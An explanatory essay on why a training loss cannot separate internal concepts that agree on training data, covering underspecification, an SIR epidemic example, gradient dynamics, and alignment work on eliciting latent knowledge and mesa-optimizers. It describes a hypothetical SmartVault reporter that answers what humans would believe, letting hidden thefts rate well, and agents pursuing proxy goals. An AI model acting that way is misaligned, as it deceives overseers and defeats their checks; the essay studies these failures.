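# Why a training loss cannot tell apart internal concepts that agree on the training data

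## What does a training loss measure, and what does it leave open?

A training loss measures how far a model's outputs are from the ones its designers want on a set of examples. Training adjusts the model until the loss is small. The loss depends only on the outputs, and a model can often produce the same outputs in more than one way. For example, a model that sorts photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe could estimate ripeness or check for the colour red. If every ripe tomato in the training photographs is red and no unripe one is, both methods give the same loss, even though they would classify a ripe yellow tomato differently.

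### Networks, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input arrives as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up values from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. The last layer produces the output, here a probability that the tomato is ripe. Most of the parameters are these weights, and the largest models have billions or trillions of parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Programmers don't set the parameters or write these detectors by hand. The detectors emerge as training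 changes the weights.

For a task like sorting tomatoes, training needs examples that come with the right answer, or label. The loss is an average over them:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here θ stands for all the parameters, f(x) for the network's output on input x, y for the label, and ℓ for a penalty that grows as the output gets worse. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If that probability is 90%, the penalty is about 0.11; at 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Training minimises the *outer loss*, called "outer" because it depends on the network only through its output. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a score, or reward, for the results. The reward plays the same role as the loss, except that training pushes it up.

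The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples each time, and settles where the gradient is zero. If several parameter settings give equally low loss, the starting point helps determine which one the network reaches.

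A low training loss is weak evidence by itself, since a large network can memorise its examples. Developers therefore run a held-out test, which measures performance on examples kept out of training. These normally come from the same *training distribution* as the training examples, meaning the same range of inputs with the same frequencies. A good held-out score shows that the network has learned something that holds across this range, but it gives no direct information about *off-distribution* inputs, which training never or almost never supplies. For example, a million more test photographs from a greenhouse that grows only red varieties would include no yellow tomatoes.

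### Concepts inside a network

An *internal concept* is a quantity that a network computes between its input and output and that rises and falls with a recognisable property of the input or of the world. It can be a single intermediate value or a combination of several. The term does not imply that the network understands the property. If some weighted sum of a network's intermediate values is high for photographs of ripe tomatoes and low for other photographs, the network contains a concept of ripeness in this sense.

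Researchers often look for concepts with a linear probe, a simple formula that they fit to the network's intermediate values to predict the property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe on a language model can score well by memorising which words carry which label, so researchers also try it on random labels as a check. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, not that the network relies on it. Elazar and colleagues tested reliance by locating the direction in the network's internal values that carries the information, removing it, and measuring how much performance changed. Reliance matters for behaviour on new inputs because a network may hold accurate information about ripeness and still decide by colour.

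Two concepts agree on an input when they give the same output for it. "Ripe" and "red" agree on a ripe red tomato and on a hard green one. They disagree on a ripe tomato of a yellow variety and on a green tomato under a red lamp. If the designers want the network to depend on ripeness, ripeness is the *intended concept*. Redness is a *rival concept*, another property that gives the same answers on the training distribution. An input on which the two disagree, such as the yellow tomato, is a *disagreement input*. The two concepts are in a *tie* when relying on either one gives the same training loss. A held-out test drawn from the training distribution does not break the tie, because the concepts give the same answers there too.

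### Underspecification: the example of an epidemic

Statisticians knew about problems of this kind long before neural networks became common. The current use of the term *underspecification* in machine learning owes much to a large study by Google researchers and collaborators, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In the journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a machine-learning pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. They call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. These predictors may behave very differently in use, as the study found for image classifiers, medical models and language models. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language summary by D'Amour and Heller (2021),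 describes the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

Underspecification is a property of the training procedure, regardless of which model a run returns. A developer who trains one network and ships it after seeing a good score may have gotten a suitable model only by luck.

The study's simplest example has no neural network in it, only two parameters, so every step is open to inspection. It uses the SIR model, a standard description of an epidemic that divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected, and removed (recovered and immune, or dead). Let S and I be the susceptible and infected shares of the population. Then

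dS/dt = −β × S × I

dI/dt = β × S × I − I/D

The parameter β is the number of people one infected person infects per day while everybody else is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everybody is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the second equation simplifies to dI/dt = (β − 1/D) × I. I therefore grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Because the early curve depends on the two parameters only through this difference, early counts of infected people can determine the difference but not β or D separately.

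A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 5 days has a growth rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 0.4 and D = 10 days, since 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. An analyst who has only the early counts cannot tell which disease produced them.

The later course depends on a different combination. Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, shows that the basic reproduction number, the number of people an infected person goes on to infect at the start of the outbreak, determines everything about the epidemic except its timing. In the present notation it is β × D, which gives 2.5 for the first disease and 4 for the second. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/r, where r is the reproduction number, and Faris's formula for the infected share at that moment is, for an outbreak that starts from very few cases,

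peak share = 1 − 1/r − (ln r)/r

For r = 2.5 this is 1 − 0.40 − 0.37, or about 23% of the population. For r = 4 it is 1 − 0.25 − 0.35, or about 40%. The table follows both diseases through a population of ten million, starting from ten infected people.

| | β = 0.5, D = 5 days | β = 0.4, D = 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| People infected on day 20 | about 4,030 | about 4,030 |
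| Reproduction number | 2.5 | 4 |
| People infected at the peak | about 2.3 million | about 4.0 million |
| Share infected by the end | about 89% | about 98% |

If a health service plans beds for the first epidemic and the second occurs, it will have far too few. Holding back some of the early days as a test set would not have revealed this risk, because both parameter pairs predict those days equally well.

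A fitting program still returns one pair of values for β and D, and in the 2020 study the starting guess for D determined which pair. A small change in β changes the growth rate by the same amount, but a small change in D changes it by only 1/D² times as much. With time in days, the slope of the loss in the direction of D is therefore 1/25 of the slope in the direction of β at a starting guess of D = 5, and 1/100 at a starting guess of D = 10. As a result, gradient descent corrects the growth rate almost entirely by moving β. Once the growth rate is right, the loss is flat in both directions and the fit stops, so the reported estimate of D is little more than the starting guess. Starting from 5 gives roughly the milder epidemic, and starting from 10 gives roughly the worse one.

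The tie in this example is only approximate. In the model with β = 0.5, the pool of susceptible people drains slightly faster, and by day 20 the two curves differ by about two people out of 4,030. That would be enough to tell the models apart if the data had no noise. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, note that in principle only one pair of parameters fits noise-free data exactly. They then simulated an epidemic with a true reproduction number of 3 in a population of ten million, added random errors to the daily counts and fitted the model, repeating the whole process 1,000 times. The estimates lay close to a line of constant growth rate, with reproduction numbers from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data continued until over half the population had caught the disease.

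Epidemiologists had the same problem in the first weeks of COVID-19, when research groups published quite different reproduction numbers. *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* traces such disagreements to two inputs, the growth rate and the generation interval, which is the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. During exponential growth, researchers can estimate the growth rate from case counts, but they have to get the generation interval from other data, such as records of who infected whom, or assume it. More weeks of exponential growth would have made the growth rate estimate more precise but helped very little in estimating the generation interval.

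### Ties and structural conflicts

A model can also rely on the wrong property because the wrong property scores better. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) distinguish this failure from underspecification and attribute it to a structural mismatch between the training data and the intended use. Their example of such a mismatch is models that classify photographs of skin lesions. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with surgical ink before it is photographed, so ink in the photograph is correlated with a cancer label.

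For example, suppose that the look of the lesion is enough to classify 90 photographs in 100 correctly, and that the ink, which reflects the doctor's own suspicion, is enough to classify five of the remaining ten. A model that uses both gets 95 right. Training on these photographs favours it over the model the designers want, which ignores the ink, and adding more photographs from the same clinics strengthens that preference. This is a *structural conflict*, meaning that a wrong solution scores better than the right one on this distribution. The designers must either change the data or accept a worse score.

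Now suppose instead that the look of the lesion is enough to get all 95, and that a model relying on the ink also gets 95. The right solution is then among the best-scoring ones, and training could return it without losing accuracy. But the score doesn't favour it, because the other solution scores just as well. Which solution emerges may depend on details that nobody thought of as choices. D'Amour and Heller list the random numbers that initialise the network, the order of the data and even the hardware.

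The two failures call for different responses. In a conflict, the loss mismeasures what the designers want, and a better optimiser makes matters worse. In a tie, the loss may be correct on every example it covers, but something else has to select the solution, and the designers can try to influence what that is.

This matters because AI designers want a system's goals to rest on a particular concept, such as what would actually help the user, and training is their main way to instill it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most current methods of aligning AI with human intentions work by shaping the training data, and so affect a model's internal structure only indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend, but even when the objective is right about every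 training example, two different concepts can fit those examples equally well.

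## How does the argument from equal loss run?

The tomato sorter is one case of a general argument, which needs two premises:

1. The outer loss depends on a model only through its outputs on the training inputs.
2. The intended concept and a rival concept have the same value on every training input.
3. Take two models that are alike except that one computes its output from the intended concept and the other from the rival. By premise 2, they give the same output on every training input.
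4. By premise 1, they therefore have the same loss.
5. So a low loss is no reason to expect the model that relies on the intended concept rather than the one that relies on the rival.

### The formal version

Write C(x) for the value of the intended concept on input x, R(x) for the value of the rival, and g for the rest of the calculation, which turns that value into an output. The two models are then g(C(x)) and g(R(x)). If C(x) = R(x) on every input that the training distribution supplies, then for every example

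ℓ(g(C(x)), y) = ℓ(g(R(x)), y)

and the averages are equal too. This includes the expected loss, which is the average over the whole training distribution and not just over the examples that happened to be drawn from it. The equation holds for any penalty ℓ and any labels y, so neither a different penalty nor a larger sample from the same distribution would break the tie.

A network can also blend the two concepts. For any number w, the blend w × C(x) + (1 − w) × R(x) equals C(x) wherever C and R agree. A model that uses only ripeness (w = 1), one that uses only redness (w = 0) and one that uses half of each (w = 0.5) therefore all have the same training loss. They differ on a ripe yellow tomato, where ripeness is 1, redness is 0 and the blend is w.

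On real data, the losses may be only approximately equal. If the concepts disagree on one input in a million and no single penalty exceeds 10, the expected losses differ by at most 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001, because the penalties are equal on all other inputs. A training set of 10,000 examples has about a 99% chance of containing no inputs where the concepts disagree, in which case the training losses are exactly equal.

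Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the conclusion precise:

odds after seeing the loss = odds before × P(this loss | intended) / P(this loss | rival)

The odds here are those of the intended model against the rival. Both models would produce the same loss, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose we expect, from experience with similar networks, that training returns nine ripeness models for every redness model. A near-perfect score then leaves the odds at nine to one. It rules out models that fit the photographs badly, but it doesn't help us choose between these two.

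When two concepts give equal loss, something other than the loss may still favour one of them strongly and reliably, possibly the intended one. Equal loss therefore doesn't imply that the choice is random, that the two outcomes are equally likely, or that the model learns the rival.

Developers sometimes add a term to the loss that penalises large weights. Premise 1 then fails, because two models with the same outputs can have different total losses. Premise 2 can fail even when two properties always coincide in the data, because it also concerns the quantities that the network computes to track them. Suppose that ripeness and redness always coincide in the photographs, but the network has to estimate ripeness from the texture of the skin and gets two photographs in 100 wrong. If it can detect redness without error, using redness gives a lower loss, so this is a structural conflict.

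### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a case in which the rival concept is a human's belief. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and many other sensors and actuators. Humans can watch the camera, but they can't work out how to use the actuators to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. The core of the AI system is a *predictor*, a network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. Humans judge how good the predicted videos look, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve.

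Some actions would produce a good video even though the diamond is missing, such as putting a false picture in front of the camera or leaving a convincing copy on the pedestal. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its internal values. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses those values to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

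Training the reporter requires examples with known answers, so humans label only easy scenarios, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that correctly answers questions about these scenarios will also answer correctly when a stronger AI carries out plans that no human can follow.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, used to infer the probable values of unseen variables from seen ones. The predictor's variables need not match the human ones. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

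One possible reporter is the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's variables into human ones, here by searching the points in space until it finds the diamond. Another is the *human simulator*, which takes only the video and the actions, runs them through a copy of human reasoning, and gives the answer a human viewer would reach. The direct translator relies on the intended concept, the diamond's actual location, while the human simulator relies on where a human would believe the diamond to be.

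| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | there | there | there |
| A thief carries it off in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A theft with obvious camera tampering | gone | gone | gone |
| A theft behind a convincing false picture | none (not in training) | gone | there |

Both reporters match every label in training, so they have identical loss. Christiano and colleagues conclude only that it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. They don't estimate how likely the human simulator is. They want a training method that works even in the worst case, so the possibility is enough for them to reject this one. They do set aside one rival, a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary methods of favouring simpler solutions to exclude it. They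 then try richer datasets and penalties designed to favour the direct translator, and argue that none of these is enough in the worst case.

The losses are identical only if the labels contain no errors. Suppose that humans label 10,000 scenarios and a trick fools them in 20. The human simulator reproduces the 20 mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator gives the true answers and matches only 9,980, so the human simulator has the lower loss. Perfect labels would only make the two losses equal; they would not give the direct translator an advantage.

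Inputs on which the concepts disagree could also become common in use, even if they never occur in training, because the system searches for plans that get good ratings. If the reporter is a human simulator, it answers "there" after a perfectly hidden theft, so the theft rates as highly as a successful defence. If hiding a theft is easier than preventing it, the search will tend to find plans that hide it.

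The argument from equal loss doesn't require the network to have any goal, though the name "human simulator" may suggest a system that wants to please its audience. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an essay on the same problem (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), rejects that reading because the reporter may simply work out answers for itself, much as a human would, if this is easier than decoding the predictor's unfamiliar variables. It adds that many other reporters could do this with somewhat different reasoning and still answer every question that humans can answer. Whatever their aims, they would fail on harder questions because they lack the ability to answer them.

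### From concepts to goals

The argument also applies to a network's goals, if it has any. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) studies networks that search through possible actions or plans for those that score highest on an internal objective. It calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. In the paper's simplest example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In training, an agent whose internal objective is to reach something red earns the same reward as one whose objective is to reach a door. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that seeks red things may go to the red objects.

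They express the relation between reward and internal objective as two nested maximisations:

θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

A policy π is a way of choosing actions, and E stands for the average over training situations. In the lower line, the network with parameters θ follows the policy that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. In the upper line, training selects the parameters whose policy earns the most reward, O_base. The internal objective does not appear in the upper line and affects selection only through the policy, so two internal objectives that lead to the same policy in training give the same reward.

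Hubinger and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong objective. They reason that only one internal objective matches the reward everywhere, while many match it only in training. This inference needs a further premise about how often training reaches each objective, because the wrong objectives could be numerous but rarely reached. For example, most of the words in a newspaper are common, even though a dictionary contains far more rare words than common ones.

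In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave more weight to this further premise. His example was an agent trained on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the end. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, the agent might go to the end or to the arrow, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in training. According to Hubinger, the outcome depends on the inductive biases of the training process, meaning whatever leads it to produce one solution rather than another that fits equally well.

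Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect highly capable AI to be lethal. He writes that developers have no general way to put particular inner properties into a system, as opposed to "observable outer ones you can run a loss function over". He also argues that training hard on an exact, simple loss doesn't produce a system that keeps pursuing that loss in new circumstances. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, directly and through relatives, but humans don't explicitly pursue this and they invented contraception.

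This is a prediction about which solutions training will find, and equal loss alone can't support it. The evolutionary evidence is a single case, and not a clean example of a tie. Early humans had no concept of a gene, so selection never acted on a population containing both people who cared about spreading their genes and otherwise similar people who cared about food, sex and children. The case does show that a long, consistent selection process can produce capable agents with goals other than the one it selects for. But it is much weaker evidence about a network that already contains both the intended concept and its rival.

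Yudkowsky also contrasts goals with beliefs. Training corrects a wrong belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but training does not correct a goal that fits the loss on the training cases and departs from it elsewhere. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, since two beliefs can also fit the same data equally well, as the right and wrong infectious periods both fitted the early case counts in the epidemic example. But the wrong period will eventually lead to predictions that fail, and a system that keeps learning from what it observes can then correct itself. An agent whose objective is to reach red things gets no comparable signal, because it achieves that objective when it reaches a red object in a maze with blue doors.

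### Did the reward single out one concept?

In the maze with red doors, the agent got its reward because it reached a door, and the door's colour made no difference. So training may seem to have selected one concept, even though the two always occurred together. Philosophers have argued over a very similar question about natural selection.

*What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, develops an argument that Fodor had made in a 2008 paper. One of its examples is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Any animal that has one trait has the other, so whenever pumping spreads through a population, the noise spreads too. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that natural selection, which has no mind, can't distinguish between two traits that always occur together. They conclude that there can't be a general theory of how selection produces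 adaptations.

In response, Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait if organisms with it survive and reproduce better on average, and selection for it only if having the trait causes them to do so. So there was selection of both pumping and thumping, but selection for pumping only. Sober (2008), *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, illustrates the same point with a toy that sorts marbles through a filter with round holes. All the round marbles are red, and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles pass through, but they pass because they are round. A round green marble would also have passed.

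In a 2010 reply, Ned Block and Philip Kitcher accused Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini of denying that there is any fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call that view preposterous in a response written for the paperback edition. They accept that such facts exist and that scientists can discover them. An experimenter can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by serving each without the other. But natural selection, they argue, can't run an experiment. It responds only to the correlation between a trait and reproductive success, which is the same for both traits.

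Sober has the stronger argument. If pumping blood causes animals to survive, then there is selection for pumping, whether or not anything recognises this. Biologists can establish such facts by intervening. For example, if two genes always occur together, biologists can disable each gene separately, then both, and compare how well the animals do. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that this makes the theory empty, because "selected for" would then just mean "causes reproductive success" and couldn't explain reproductive success. But biologists mainly want to explain why a trait became common, and the trait's benefit to its bearers explains that.

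A reward can have one definite cause even when several properties always accompany it. An example from Hubinger and colleagues helps to answer the separate question of whether that cause determines what the learner takes up. An agent can press a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns on the lamp. The reward depends only on whether the lamp is on. The intervention test confirms this, because pressing the button would earn nothing if someone disconnected the lamp, and the agent would still get the reward if someone lit the lamp by other means. In Sober's terms, there is selection for lighting the lamp.

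That result describes the grader, whatever process hands out the reward. Learning about the agent requires applying the same test to its internal objective. Suppose that one agent maximises lamp light and another maximises button presses. Both press the button as often as they can, so swapping one objective for the other would not change the reward. Neither objective causes a higher reward than the other, so by Sober's definition there is no selection for the lamp objective over the button objective. Similarly, the marble filter selects for roundness but not for any particular way of becoming round. Marbles cast in a round mould and marbles ground into shape pass equally well.

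The reward comes with the light, ten seconds after the press, and this timing is evidence about its cause. An agent that reasoned about the source of its rewards could use the delay to work out that they come from the lamp, but it would earn no more in training by doing so. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that an environment can hold enough information to identify the right objective and still fail to separate the agents that have it from those that don't.

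In the SmartVault, the causal answer favours the wrong concept. During training, the diamond's position affects the video, the video affects what the human believes, and the belief determines the label. If a thief removed the diamond without changing the video, the belief and the label would stay the same. The label would change if a misleading video changed the belief while the diamond stayed in place. The diamond's position therefore affects the label only through the human's belief. If the cause of the labels determined what the reporter learned, training would produce the human simulator, which Christiano and colleagues describe as "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

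A defender of the objection could still say that a learner's history determines what its internal states are about. *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism* (Rosenberg, 2012) defends one such theory, teleosemantics, which holds that neural circuitry gets its content from natural selection and, within a single life, from learning by reinforcement. On a simple version of the view, the circuitry that makes a frog snap at passing flies is about flies, because catching flies led evolution to preserve it. The button-pressing agent's internal state might likewise count as being about the lamp. But a frog will also snap at a small, dark, moving pellet, and the agent will keep pressing the button after someone unplugs the lamp.

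## Does the gradient depend only on behaviour?

The gradient also depends on a network's internals. Two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, but a gradient step can change them differently, because the slope of the loss for each weight depends on how the network uses that weight. Whether this helps to distinguish between concepts that agree on the training data depends on which internals training favours.

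### How the internals enter the update

Suppose that the last step of a network adds up two internal concepts:

y = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the values of the concepts, w₁ and w₂ are the weights on them, and y is the output. If the target is c and the penalty is half the squared error, ½(y − c)², the gradient has these entries:

slope for w₁ = (y − c) × z₁

slope for w₂ = (y − c) × z₂

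A gradient step multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. The slope is the product of the output error, y − c, which depends only on behaviour, and the activity feeding the weight, which is internal.

For weights further back, the slope also depends on the weights between them and the output. If the network computes z₁ as u₁ × x₁, where x₁ comes from an earlier layer, the slope for u₁ is (y − c) × w₁ × x₁. The more heavily the output already relies on a concept, the more strongly an error changes the weights that compute it.

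Let c be 1 for a ripe tomato and −1 for an unripe one. Let z₁ track redness and z₂ track ripeness, which the network estimates from the skin's texture. In network A, redness is a strong signal, with z₁ = 3c and z₂ = c. Their weights are 0.15 and 0.05. In network B, both signals equal c and both weights are 0.25. Both networks output 0.5c on every training photograph, so they have the same loss. After one step with a learning rate of 0.05, network A outputs 0.75c and network B outputs 0.55c.

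The updates can differ even when two networks agree on every possible input. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a network that multiplies its input by m₁ and then by m₂, and has to learn to return the input unchanged. Any pair with m₁ × m₂ = 1 does this. The slope for each multiplier contains the other as a factor, so on the same example the slope for m₁ is half as large at (m₁, m₂) = (2, 0.5) as at (1, 1), and the slope for m₂ is twice as large.

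Some training methods exploit this freedom. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, move a network's parameters to a distant point with the same loss, chosen so that later steps make faster progress. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) describes this as searching for the equivalent point with the largest gradient. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, derive a method for training language models as a variant of the same idea. Their method trained models with up to eight billion active parameters 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, a standard method.

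### Two concepts and one output

Suppose redness has strength a and ripeness has strength b, so that z₁ = a × c and z₂ = b × c on all training data. The concepts are tied because any weights with a × w₁ + b × w₂ = 1 give the correct output on every photograph. These weights form a line. One point on it uses only redness, another uses only ripeness, and the rest use both.

Gradient descent from zero weights reaches one particular point on the line. With a = 3, b = 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, training goes as follows.

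| Step | Weight on redness | Weight on ripeness | Output for a ripe red tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 0.0875 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

Both weights respond to the same error, so every step changes them in the ratio a to b, and they stay in that ratio throughout. Write them as t × a and t × b. The output for a ripe tomato is then t × (a² + b²), which reaches 1 when t = 1/(a² + b²). Redness supplies a × w₁ of that output, so

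share of redness = a²/(a² + b²)

The formula squares each concept's strength because a stronger concept gets a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger value.

The division makes no difference on the training data. It matters for a ripe yellow tomato, where redness (−a) and ripeness (+b) have opposite signs.

| Strength of redness | Strength of ripeness | Share of redness | Output for a ripe yellow tomato |
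|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 90% | −0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 10% | 0.8 |

When the two strengths are equal, the network favours neither answer. When redness is stronger, it classifies the ripe yellow tomato as unripe and wrongly classifies a green tomato under a red lamp as ripe, with an output of 0.8. Swapping the strengths makes both answers correct. Nothing in the calculation identifies ripeness as the intended concept, and the designers' intentions can change the result only by affecting the strengths, the data or the starting weights.

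### Starting points, weight decay and products

Suppose instead that a = b = 1 and training starts with the weights at (0, 1), so that the network relies entirely on ripeness. Its output is already correct on every photograph, so the error and both slopes are zero, and neither weight changes. A network that starts at (1, 0) keeps relying on redness for the same reason, so here the starting weights alone determine which concept the network uses.

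Weight decay, a common form of the penalty on large weights, changes this. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so the larger weight loses more. The output then falls slightly short of the target, and correcting that error raises both weights equally. Weight therefore shifts slowly from ripeness to redness until the two weights are close to (0.5, 0.5), the point on the line where the sum of their squares is smallest. If decay removes 0.05% of each weight per step and the learning rate is 0.05, the gap between the weights takes about 1,400 steps to halve, while an error in the output takes about seven.

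With a = 3 and b = 1, the same drift ends close to (0.3, 0.1). A network that started by relying only on the intended concept would end up getting 90% of its output from the rival, and its behaviour on the training data would barely change along the way.

The way the network stores its weights also matters. Let each weight be the product of two equal factors, as happens when a signal has to pass through two layers. The slope for each factor contains the other factor, so a product grows at a rate proportional to its current size as well as to the strength of its concept. With small steps, if the product for ripeness has grown by a factor of k, the product for redness has grown by k³. If both start at 0.001, training stops when

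3 × 0.001 × k³ + 0.001 × k = 1

The solution is k ≈ 6.92. Redness then supplies 99.3% of the output and ripeness 0.7%, compared with 90% and 10% when the weights were single numbers. Starting both products at 0.000001 reduces ripeness's share to about 0.007%. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) cites Woodworth and colleagues, who found that gradient descent on such products, from very small starting values, acts like a penalty on the sum of the weights' sizes. Among the solutions that fit the data, the one with the smallest penalty puts all the weight on the strongest concept.

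A weaker concept can end up supplying most of the output if its product starts out larger. For example, if the product for ripeness, the weaker concept, starts at 0.5 and the product for redness starts at 0.001, ripeness ends with about 98% of the output. If both factors for redness start at zero, redness never enters the output, because each factor's slope is multiplied by the other factor and so both slopes are zero.

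So even though the loss is the same whichever concept the network uses, the update mainly increases its reliance on the concept that is strong or already in use, whether or not that is the intended one. Someone who knew the strengths and the starting weights could predict which concept the network would come to rely on. Trained networks measurably tend to rely on simple or easily extracted features, and differences in strength could be one cause.

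### What happens after the network fits the data

The example with weights at (0, 1) has a counterpart in a network with nonlinear units. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that computes each step from one randomly chosen example. A network with one hidden layer is trained to fit a target that rises steadily along one direction of the input. With two hidden units, it can fit the target exactly only if one unit responds along that direction and the other along the opposite direction. With four or more, infinitely many exact fits exist, including some whose units respond along other directions and cancel each other's errors. The error is zero at every exact fit, so SGD that starts at one never moves.

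From a small random start, however, SGD brings every unit close to one of the two directions. Tsikouras and colleagues prove this without assuming weight decay or any other penalty. At first the outputs are almost zero, so the error nearly equals the target. This error pulls each unit towards one of the two directions, whatever its angle. The units line up while their weights are still small, then grow until they fit the target.

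The starting weights also determine how much each unit contributes to the network's output. Early in training, a unit's growth depends on its initial size and on how closely its initial direction matches its final one. If one unit scores twice as high as another on a measure combining the two, it ends up contributing about four times as much. Once the units have lined up, those that point the same way grow at almost the same rate, so their relative contributions barely change.

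Noisy labels keep the error from reaching zero, so training continues to change a network even after its average loss is as low as possible. In Arditi and colleagues' example, each label is the input plus a random error. SGD quickly reaches the curve m₁ × m₂ = 1, then drifts slowly along it and settles near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started. The individual gradients are smallest on average at these two points. The mean square of the gradients is proportional to m₁² + m₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). Because the steps are finite and noisy, SGD behaves approximately as if the loss included a small penalty on the squared gradient.

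The same penalty gives a more surprising result for networks with many inputs. If the labels are noisier along some coordinates than others, the first layer scales each coordinate by the fourth root of its noise variance, and the second layer undoes the scaling. A coordinate with 16 times the noise variance of another is therefore stretched twice as much, although the best solution for the whole network is still to copy its input. Weight decay reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. Arditi and colleagues then rewrote each layer's adjustable part as a product of two matrices, without changing which functions the network could represent. With this change, SGD drove that part to zero in both layers, so each layer passed its input through unchanged.

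These results concern small networks, and Arditi and colleagues don't yet know when the approximate penalty predicts SGD's choice correctly. The competing solutions also compute the same function, so no input makes their outputs differ, unlike in the tomato example.

### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks can behave identically and still differ internally. It compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, which shows its behaviour on every input that matters. Plotting a hidden unit's value at every pixel gives a picture of what that unit computes.

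The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the software mutated and combined the networks that produced them to make the next generation. Nobody set a target, and over many generations visitors arrived at a picture of a skull.

To make the comparison fair, Kumar and colleagues first converted the skull network into a regular layered form without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the finished skull image. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent on the full 256 × 256 image, its output looked like the same picture.

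The hidden units of the two networks have little in common. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers produce a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output.

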